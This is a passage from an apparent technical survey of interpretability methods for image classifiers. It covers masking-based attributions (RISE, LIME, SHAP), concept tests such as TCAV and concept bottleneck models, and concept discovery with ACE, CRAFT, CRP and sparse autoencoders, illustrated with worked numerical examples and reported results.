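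Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as the reference for judging how faithful their Grad-CAM maps were. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's agreement with occlusion was higher, but still weak for two methods that are supposed to locate the same evidence.

### RISE

A single square has a fixed size, and a cue may be larger, smaller or in several places. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover random combinations of regions instead. The program fills a 7 × 7 grid with zeros and ones at random, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. It repeats this 4,000 times for VGG-16 and 8,000 times for the deeper ResNet-50. A pixel's attribution is the average output over the masks $M$ that keep it:

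$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

The toy classifier from the previous section has a logit of 2.5 with both the object and the tag, 1 with the object alone, 1.5 with the tag alone and 0 with neither. If each is visible in half of the masks, the object's attribution is (2.5 + 1)/2 = 1.75 and the tag's is (2.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2. A third region with no effect on the logit would still get 1.25, the average over all four cases, so RISE scores are meaningful only relative to the rest of the map.

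Using RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's evidence for labeling a photograph of sheep "cow" came from the one black sheep. They also acknowledge that some maps are noisy because RISE samples only a few thousand of the possible masks.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, the method behind a well-known experiment with huskies and wolves. It first divides the image into superpixels, patches of adjacent pixels that look alike. It then creates many copies with random sets of superpixels greyed out, runs the network on all of them, and fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible:

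$$\min_g \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the image and $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, with one entry per superpixel. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, so the fit mostly reflects the network's behaviour near the original. The fitted superpixel weights are the attributions, and Ribeiro and colleagues limit how many are non-zero to keep the explanation short. For the toy classifier, LIME would recover 1 for the object and 1.5 for the tag, since their effects add up.

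When the effects of masking aren't additive, a linear model can only approximate them. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that a network may be too nonlinear for any linear explanation to be faithful, even for images close to the original, but they note that users can detect this from the error of the fit.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a way of dividing credit from game theory. The regions of the image are the players, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. Region $i$ receives its Shapley value:

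$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $M$ regions. This amounts to uncovering the regions one at a time, noting how much each one changes the output, and averaging over all possible orders.

In a hypothetical X-ray with two regions, the lungs and a tag, the pneumonia logit is 0 when both are covered, 2 when only the lungs are visible, 3 when only the tag is visible, and 4 when both are visible.

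| Order of uncovering | Lungs add | Tag adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs, then tag | 2 | 2 |
| Tag, then lungs | 1 | 3 |
| **Average (SHAP)** | **1.5** | **2.5** |

The SHAP values sum to 4, the whole logit. Occlusion would give 1 for the lungs and 2 for the tag, which leaves 1 unaccounted for. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, occlusion measures only the effect of adding each region last, when everything else is already visible.

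Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions sum to the difference between the output and its value with nothing visible; an absent feature gets zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, regardless of which other features are visible, its attribution doesn't fall. The proof doesn't specify how to cover a region, and changing the fill changes $v$.

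Calculating Shapley values exactly is also impractical for most images, since 50 regions have about $10^{15}$ subsets. Kernel SHAP samples some of these subsets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but it weights the samples so that the model's coefficients approximate Shapley values. It gives the most weight to copies of the image with almost all or almost none of the regions covered.

### When either of two cues is enough

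Suppose the pneumonia logit is 2 when the lungs, the tag, or both are visible, and 0 otherwise. Covering only one of them leaves the logit at 2 because the other is still visible.

| Method | Lungs | Tag | Region with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| SHAP | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An auditor using occlusion would conclude that the network ignores the tag, yet a tag on a healthy patient's X-ray could produce a false alarm. LIME assigns importance to both regions if the copy with both covered has meaningful weight, and to neither if that weight is negligible.

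*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the same failure for any method that removes one thing at a time. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tests for it by constructing two image features that each produce the same output alone as they do together, then checking whether an explanation credits them equally. SHAP does split the credit equally, but this can make a cue look unimportant when it is spread over many patches. If a network recognises cows by grass, and any one of 20 grass superpixels is enough, each gets only a twentieth of the credit.

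### Masked images are unlike anything seen in training

A CNN can't skip part of its input, so masking methods have to fill the covered region with something. All four methods assume that this only removes information, but Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the fill can also create evidence, for example by making an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background look like a balloon. The fill can even imitate the cue. If the toy classifier's tag is a bright corner, covering an empty corner with a white square raises the logit from 1 to 2.5.

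Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that masking can itself distort a CNN's predictions. When they blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", classes that resemble the pattern of black squares. The predictions often changed even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first, and once a quarter of the image was gone, they bore little relation to its content.

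Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight different fill colours, using square patches as the regions instead of superpixels. The patches it ranked highest for the ResNet agreed across colours only slightly more than randomly chosen patches would. Removing those patches changed the predictions about as fast as removing random ones, so an erasure test did not distinguish LIME's explanations from random ones. They reduced the problem by retraining the ResNet on images with half of the patches missing. This helps developers who can retrain, but the explanations then apply to the retrained network rather than the original.

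Vision transformers can leave out covered patches entirely, and in the same experiments they mostly kept their original predictions. Standard CNNs still have the problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) again contrasts transformers that classify partly masked photographs correctly with a ResNet-50 that gets them wrong. Another remedy is to replace the grey with plausible generated content, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) does for LIME, but this adds a second model with errors of its own.

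Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, note that researchers have also redesigned CNNs to suppress the influence of covered regions, but that such changes are often difficult and specific to one architecture. Their own method leaves the network and masks unchanged and fits a linear formula, $Wz + b$, that turns the logits $z$ of masked images into predictions closer to those for the complete images. On brain scans, where masking irrelevant areas had pushed predictions towards "healthy" while the tumour was still visible, the correction improved LIME and SHAP explanations. Their image classifier was a vision transformer, so they did not test whether the method benefits CNNs. Some caution is also warranted because the correction is trained to match the original prediction even when the mask has hidden the evidence for it.

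### The regions decide what can be found

LIME and SHAP can assign importance only to the regions they start with. LIME usually divides an image into about 50 superpixels, so each covers roughly 1,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. A tag of 10 × 20 pixels could share a superpixel with part of a shoulder, and the map would highlight both. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise and partly hidden objects disrupt superpixel segmentation, and lets users draw the regions by hand. Drawing them works well for someone who already suspects the tag. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) addresses the same problem in scanned documents, where segmentation also determines which regions the explanation can score.

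*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) changes how the regions are chosen. The method thresholds the image at successive grey levels, collects the connected bright and dark areas, and fills their holes. The resulting shapes are either separate or nested, as with a letter on a label on a dark background. Kernel SHAP then treats each shape as a player. The method also records each shape's size and geometry, so an explanation can read "a small circle supports this class", and users can total these descriptions across a dataset. A label that recurs as a small rectangle in the explanations for pneumonia would stand out in those totals.

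The evaluation uses two scores introduced by Petsiuk and colleagues. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and measures the area under the class-probability curve, so a smaller area is better. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. The results below are averages over two CNNs and a vision transformer. In the Waterbirds dataset, bird type correlates with a land or water background.

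| Method | ImageNet: deletion / insertion | Waterbirds: deletion / insertion | Seconds per image (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.253 / 0.685 | 0.420 / 0.852 | 0.02 |
| Kernel SHAP with superpixels | 0.223 / 0.736 | 0.337 / 0.890 | 0.82 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.126 / 0.876 | 0.257 / 0.889 | 0.13 |

The better regions clearly help on ImageNet, but on Waterbirds they improve only the deletion score. Both scores rely on altered images, so they have the problem that Jain and colleagues found. In a study, 43 participants preferred MorphoSHAP's explanations in 60% of trials, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

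MorphoSHAP still fills absent shapes with mid-grey, and Prabhakaran and colleagues expect it to do worse when a prediction depends on fine texture. It also never masks pixels outside the extracted shapes. If a network relied on a cue in those pixels, every altered copy of the image would still contain it, and no shape's score would reflect it.

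## How can one test whether a network uses a named concept?

With a saliency map, a person has to name the cue. An auditor can instead start with a named concept and look for it in the network's internal responses. But a network may encode a concept without using it in its prediction, a distinction that Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) draw in *α-TCAV*.

### Matching single filters to labels

The simplest place to look for a concept is a single filter, often called a unit. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the feature maps of units with photographs in which people had labelled more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel.

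For each unit, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its responses exceed across the whole dataset. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph and marks the pixels above the threshold. It then compares the marked pixels $M$ with the pixels $L_c$ that carry the label $c$, using intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

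The sums run over the images $x$. If a unit marks 400 pixels, grass covers 1,000, and the two overlap on 200, the IoU is 200/1,200, or about 0.17. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04.

That cut-off is low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.3. Scores are low partly because a unit marks only about 0.5% of all pixels. If grass covers 5% of them, a unit that marks only grass can't score above 0.1. However, a unit with half of its marks outside the grass would still score 0.048 and pass as a grass detector.

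Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts line up with single units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early CNN, so that each new unit was a combination of the old ones. The rotated layer contained the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so individual units in this network match nameable concepts more often than arbitrary directions do. The method would still miss a concept that the network spreads over many units. It would also miss a hospital tag, even if a single unit detected it well, unless someone had outlined tags in the labelled photographs.

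A unit can match a concept without the network using that unit to classify images, so one can test for use by setting the unit to zero and measuring the change in accuracy. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, with a VGG-16 that classifies 365 kinds of scene. The four most important units for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. When these four of the 512 units were set to zero, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the top 20 set to zero, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed (53.3% to 52.6%).

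If setting the units labeled with a concept to zero changes a network's decisions, that is direct evidence that the network uses those units. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the concept, because a unit labeled "snow" may also respond to other white surfaces, and setting it to zero removes both responses.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, dropped the requirement that a concept occupy a single unit. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The user defines the concept with example images, without having to outline it in each image or choose from a fixed list of labels.

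To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects images of striped things and a set of random images. For some concepts, 30 images from a search engine were enough. The user runs both sets through the network and records each image's activations at one chosen layer as a vector $a$. A linear classifier then learns weights $w$ and a bias $b$ such that $w \cdot a + b$ is positive for the striped images and negative for the random ones. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the two sides and points towards the striped side. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v$, is $w$ scaled to length 1.

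The classifier's accuracy on held-out images indicates whether the layer encodes the concept. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier to separate in later layers. High accuracy does not prove that the layer encodes the concept, because the classifier may have learned something that merely accompanies it, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show in *Probing the Probes*.

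To find out whether the prediction uses the concept, the user turns to photographs of zebras. For each photograph $x$, backpropagation gives the gradient $g(x)$ of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's responses. Its product with the CAV is the directional derivative:

$$D(x) = g(x) \cdot v$$

$D(x)$ is positive if a small step towards stripes would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $D(x)$ is positive.

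Suppose the layer has only two units and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Five zebra photographs give these derivatives:

| Photograph | Gradient | Derivative | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | (−1, 0.2) | −0.6 + 0.16 = −0.44 | No |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22 | Yes |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36 | Yes |
| 5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.10 | Yes |

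Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8.

The score is the share of derivatives that are positive, so it ignores their size. If the four positive derivatives were a hundred times smaller, the score would still be 0.8, although the average derivative would fall from 0.25 to −0.08. A score of 0.8 therefore means that moving towards stripes would raise the logit in 80% of the photographs, not that stripes account for 80% of anything or even matter much. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could include size, but they preferred the share because it is easy to interpret.

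A related problem, as Schnoor and colleagues point out, is that the score treats a derivative of zero as if it were negative. If a network ignored stripes and every derivative was exactly zero, the score would be 0, which a reader would take to mean that stripes always count against "zebra". Like the plain gradient, the derivative also misses a cue whose effect has levelled off.

### Is the score more than chance?

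Any two sets of images, even random ones, produce a CAV. In the example above, the direction (0, 1) represents no particular concept, but it also scores 0.8. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. For zebras, this test ruled out a misleadingly high score for "dotted" at one layer.

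Researchers now often compare the scores with those of random CAVs instead. This is a better baseline than 0.5, since the scores of meaningless directions need not average 0.5 for a given network, class and fixed random set. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) applies a recent version of this test to two CNNs, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, and to a vision transformer. It trains 20 CAVs per concept, each with a new sample of concept images and random images, and another 20 to separate one fixed random set from other random sets. It then compares the concept scores with the random ones using a Welch t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, and corrects for testing seven concepts. The effect size is the difference between the two averages.

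Neither test measures how important the concept is. If scores vary by about 0.1 from run to run, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is clearly statistically significant.

The scores can also be unstable. Turning the CAV in the example by 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), changes the fifth derivative from 0.10 to −0.10, and the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6. More concept images would make the CAV steadier, but Schnoor and colleagues show that this doesn't help when a concept's true influence is close to zero, because the smallest remaining error still decides the sign. They replace the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one:

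$$\text{score}_\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \Phi\big(\alpha\, D(x)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of photographs, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so a derivative near zero counts as about half a vote. With $\alpha = 5$, turning the CAV changes the score only from 0.71 to 0.64. The user has to choose $\alpha$. One of the choices that Schnoor and colleagues derive makes each vote an estimate of the probability that the concept's influence is positive. They also advise training one CAV on all the available images, instead of the usual practice of dividing the images among many CAVs and averaging the scores.

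The score also depends on which layer is tested. *E-TCAV* (2026) reports that scores from the second-to-last layer agree strongly with those from nearby layers but less with those from more distant ones. An auditor who tests several layers may well find one that gives the expected answer. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that small changes to the concept images can shift a score substantially, and that a score can also reflect the influence of correlated concepts.

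### A test with a planted cue

The best early evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues added a spurious cue to images. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on a dataset with a different proportion of wrong captions. They then tested each network on photographs without captions, where its accuracy should fall if it had relied on the captions.

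For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, some relied on the caption, and they relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores for "caption" and "picture" followed the same pattern. The researchers then showed 50 online workers saliency maps from two of the networks, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to each network. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

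TCAV did much better here, but it had an advantage because the researchers knew about the captions and could make a CAV for them. A saliency map has to reveal a caption to someone who has not been told what to look for.

In ordinary networks, where the right answer is unknown, the results are mostly plausible. For example, "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. A more troubling result was the high score of the concept "female" for the class "apron". For zebras, Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs, which separate striped images from dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones. The choice of comparison images changes the meaning of the direction, because a classifier can separate stripes from random photographs by detecting any regular texture.

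### Why a difference of means resists noise

A linear classifier learns the weights that best separate the two sets, and these may not point in the direction in which the concept changes the responses. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to distractors, which are variations in the responses that are unrelated to the concept.

Suppose stripes raise the first of two units by 1 and leave the second alone, while the brightness $n$ of a photograph raises both units equally. Striped photographs then give $(1 + n, n)$ and the others give $(n, n)$. If brightness varies a lot, the first unit alone can't separate the two sets, but the first unit minus the second is always 1 with stripes and 0 without. The classifier therefore learns a CAV of (0.71, −0.71). Stripes have no effect on the second unit, but it gets a large weight because subtracting it cancels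 the brightness.

Pahde and colleagues instead subtract the average response without the concept from the average response with it:

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

This method is called Pattern-CAV. If the photographs in both sets are equally bright on average, the brightness cancels and the result is (1, 0), the true direction.

The choice between the two CAVs can change the test's result. If the zebra logit depends only on the second unit, its gradient is (0, 1), and stripes have no influence on it. The classifier's CAV gives a derivative of −0.71 for every photograph and so a TCAV score of 0, which wrongly suggests that stripes always lower the zebra logit. The Pattern-CAV gives a derivative of 0. With a limited number of photographs, the estimated Pattern-CAV would be slightly off, so a single run could still give a TCAV score of 0 or 1, but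 the scores from repeated runs would average about 0.5.

A classifier's weights also depend on the scale of the responses. If one unit's responses become ten times larger, its weight in an unregularised logistic regression becomes ten times smaller, while its difference of means becomes ten times larger.

Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of CAV on a VGG16, using skin images with an added timestamp, hand X-rays with increased brightness, and synthetic birds. They defined the true direction as the change in responses when an image gains the concept. At all 13 convolutional layers, Pattern-CAVs were closer to this direction, while classifier CAVs separated the images better. The definition somewhat favours Pattern-CAVs, because a difference of means estimates the average of those changes.

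The bird experiment is a more independent test. Each of its ten classes had one defining part, such as the beak, and all other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. The ideal TCAV score is therefore as far from 0.5 as possible. Pattern-CAVs achieved this for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but classifier CAVs did not. For ResNet18, every type of CAV achieved it.

Averaging removes only distractors that are unrelated to the concept. If the striped photographs are also brighter on average, brightness ends up in the Pattern-CAV too. *ConEx* (2026) still builds its CAVs from differences of means, citing their robustness. But Pahde and colleagues expect classifier CAVs to work better for deciding whether an image contains a concept, because that task depends on separating images with the concept from images without it.

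### Building the concepts in

TCAV depends on the network having learned the concept in a form that a straight direction can capture. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by training the network to predict the concepts. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, $g$, turns the image $x$ into concept values, and the second, $f$, predicts the label from those values alone:

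$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

One of their models grades arthritis in knee X-rays through ten concepts that radiologists had annotated, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identifies 200 bird species through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. In both, $g$ is a CNN.

Because the label depends only on the concept values, a person can correct one and see how the label changes. Suppose $f$ computes severity as 0.2 + 1.5 × spur + 1.0 × narrowing. If the model assigns 0.8 to the spur and 0.1 to the narrowing, the severity is 1.5. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image can set its value to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.3. In a test on the real model, replacing two concept values with the radiologists' own reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

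How well corrections work depends on how the model was trained. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts either separately, in sequence, or jointly. In joint training, a weight sets how much the concept predictions count relative to the label. When this weight was too low in the knee model, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the label predictions slightly worse, because the predicted values no longer meant what their names suggested. Later work calls one form of this problem leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises surplus information in the concept values, and the accuracy of its models rises steadily as users correct more concepts.

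The bottleneck reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, on these tasks. The jointly trained knee model did slightly better than an ordinary CNN, with an error of 0.418 against 0.441. The jointly trained bird model misclassified 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary one.

Koh and colleagues also tested the design against a spurious cue. They pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and reshuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary CNN was wrong 62.7% of the time and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. The bottleneck helps because many species share each attribute, so "black wing" appears on many backgrounds. But the model's remaining error rate suggests that the backgrounds still cause some of its errors. Nothing in the design prevents $g$ from using the background to predict a wing colour, and an explanation that lists only wings and beaks would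 not reveal that it had.

### Adding a bottleneck after training

Concept bottleneck models need concept labels for their training images, which most datasets lack. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, fit the bottleneck to a network that someone has already trained. They take a set of CAVs, each from 50 pairs of images that can come from another dataset, and measure how far an image's responses $a$ extend along each CAV $v_i$:

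$$c_i = \frac{a \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

A linear model with few non-zero weights then predicts the label from these values. If the concepts are not enough, a hybrid version adds a second linear model, the residual, that works directly on the responses. The table compares the versions on CNNs. Scores for the two skin datasets are the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

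| Task | Original | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (accuracy) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| 100 everyday classes, CIFAR100 (accuracy) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 (AUROC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC (AUROC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that eight concepts are enough to match the original model on both skin datasets. This claim is fair for HAM10000 but overstated for ISIC. Adding the residual recovers most of the lost performance, but it also lets the model bypass the concepts. If the original responses encode a ruler, the residual can use that information without any named concept revealing it.

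Even without a residual, the concept weights describe the new linear model. A large weight on "ruler" would show that the original network encodes rulers and that they help to predict the label. It would not show whether the original network's own logit depends on them, which TCAV tests more directly.

Later concept bottleneck models reduce the need for labelled concept images. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) can convert a network of any architecture into such a model, using an automatic score of how closely a unit matches a named concept. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a correction that would matter for a spurious cue. The model classified an image as "barbershop" because the concept "a sign that says barbershop" had a high value, although the image contained no such sign. Setting the value to zero corrected the prediction.

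*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) first extracts directions from the network without labels. A vision-language model then describes the images that activate each direction most and proposes names. The method writes the network's response to each image as a weighted sum of a few named concepts, discards the remainder, and trains a linear model on the sum. Its average accuracy over 11 tasks was 86.97%, against 87.38% for a linear model trained on the full responses. The network was CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match images with text. The method relies on that matching, so the result does not carry over to an ordinary CNN.

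The method is less suitable for audits because Gong and colleagues instruct the language model to give low scores to concepts that describe shortcuts, such as the background, and they remove concepts with low scores. This is sensible for building a classifier, but if the original network relied on snow to recognise wolves, "snow" might never appear on the list.

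## How are concepts found when nobody has named them?

TCAV and concept bottleneck models cover only the concepts that someone has listed in advance. If nobody thinks of the hospital tag, nobody collects pictures of tags, and the tag never gets a score. Discovery methods instead search the network's responses for recurring patterns, which people name afterwards.

### Clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts for one class at a time. ACE takes 50 photographs of the class and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each piece to the network's input size, fills the rest of the frame with grey, and records the network's activations at one late layer. Pieces the network represents similarly lie close together in activation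 space, so k-means clustering can sort them into 25 groups. ACE keeps the 40 pieces nearest the centre of each group, drops groups that seem accidental, and ranks the remaining groups by TCAV score.

The researchers ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes with Inception-V3, a CNN. For "police van", the tyres and the police lettering mattered but the asphalt did not. For "basketball", the top concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. When they removed the top five concepts from test images, the network got more than 80% of its previously correct answers wrong. They also pasted pieces of the top four concepts at random onto blank images, and for 20 classes the network still recognised more than 80% of these collages.

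ACE's rule for dropping groups is a weakness for audits. The rule is meant to remove accidents, such as a patch of grass from a single photograph. A group is kept if its pieces come from more than half of the photographs, but if they come from a quarter or fewer, it needs more than 100 pieces. Suppose a tag appears in 10 of the 50 photographs and fills one piece at each of the three resolutions. Even if its 30 pieces formed a tidy group and the tag had determined all ten predictions, ACE would discard the group.

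### Factorising the responses

ACE puts each piece into exactly one group, although a piece may show several things. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allow for mixtures. Their method cuts random rectangles from the images, which avoids the grey filling. It uses every image that the network assigned to the class, whatever the true label, so the network's mistakes are included. The responses to $n$ crops, averaged over positions, form a table $A$ with one row per crop and one column per feature map. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

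$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2$$

The double bars stand for the sum of squared errors over all entries. Each column of $W$ is a direction in activation space, in effect a CAV found without labelled examples. Each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains.

Suppose a layer has three feature maps. A crop of a saw blade gives the responses (2, 1, 0), a crop of trees gives (0, 1, 3), and a crop with both gives (2, 2, 3). Two concepts can reproduce all three sets of responses, because the third is the sum of the other two. No entry can be negative, so concepts cannot cancel each other. The solution need not be unique. Fel and colleagues saw little variation between runs but cannot guarantee this.

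The formula rewards reproducing the responses and does not involve the logit at all, so a direction can be prominent without being used. To measure use, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the responses, and runs the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index, the average share of the output's variance that remains when all the other multipliers are fixed:

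$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

If $Y = 3M_{\text{tag}} + M_{\text{lungs}}$, the tag scores 0.9 and the lungs 0.1. If either concept alone is enough, so that $Y = \max(M_{\text{tag}}, M_{\text{lungs}})$, each scores 0.6, whereas occlusion would give both zero. However, the scores are based on variance, so they don't show the direction of a concept's effect. With $Y = 3M_{\text{tag}} - M_{\text{lungs}}$, they are again 0.9 and 0.1, although the lungs now count against the class.

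CRAFT can also draw a saliency map for each concept. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary saliency map did not explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts in CRAFT's explanation looked like dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's behaviour. Participants studied a classifier's decisions with explanations, then guessed its output on new images. The score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations.

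| Task | Grad-CAM | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (a biased classifier) | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Leaves (hard for non-experts) | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped a great deal with the biased classifier. On the foxes, none of the methods tested did better than no explanation.

### A saliency map for each channel

Achtibat and colleagues use the network's own feature maps, also called channels, as the candidate concepts. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), is a modified form of LRP. It passes relevance back from the logit to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel but one to zero, and passes the remainder down to the pixels:

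$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid c) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j(x)$$

Here $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. This gives a separate saliency map for each channel, and the maps for all channels add up to the ordinary LRP map.

These maps show where the evidence for each channel is in the image. People look at example images to learn what that evidence is. Researchers usually pick the images that activate a channel most, but a channel can be active without affecting the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues instead pick the images in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction.

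One VGG-16 used a watermark to recognise a photograph of a safe. The most activating images suggested that the responsible filters detected white strokes, while the most relevant images suggested that they detected written characters. Switching off the 20 most relevant filters in the watermark's region showed that the watermark helped the network but was not decisive. One of the filters, number 361, also contributed to "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose photographs carried similar watermarks, some of them hard to see.

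For a user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to rely on a thick black border around images and another to ignore it. They then asked 25 participants per method whether the border had affected a prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

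The participants knew about the border beforehand, so the study measured how well they could confirm a suspected cue. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although their answers were close to guessing.

### Sparse autoencoders

Treating a channel as a concept fails when one channel responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's responses $h$ in terms of features $z$, of which there are many more than the layer has units:

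$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b'$$

$$\min \; \sum_h \Big( \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \Big)$$

The first term of the objective keeps the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to the original. The second adds up the feature values, so it favours descriptions that use few features. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one candidate concept.

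For example, a layer with only two units could encode grass as (1, 0), wheels as (0, 1) and tags as (0.71, 0.71), so an image with a tag activates both units. The autoencoder could describe that image as 0.71 of grass plus 0.71 of wheel, with a penalty of 1.42, or as 1 of tag, with a penalty of 1. The lower penalty favours the tag. CRAFT's factorisation has fewer concepts than units, so it could not list all three.

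The same penalty can erase a faint cue. If a tag adds an amount $a$ along its own unit-length direction, the best value for its feature is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero when $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. A tag that barely changes this layer would then have no feature, even if later layers amplify the change.

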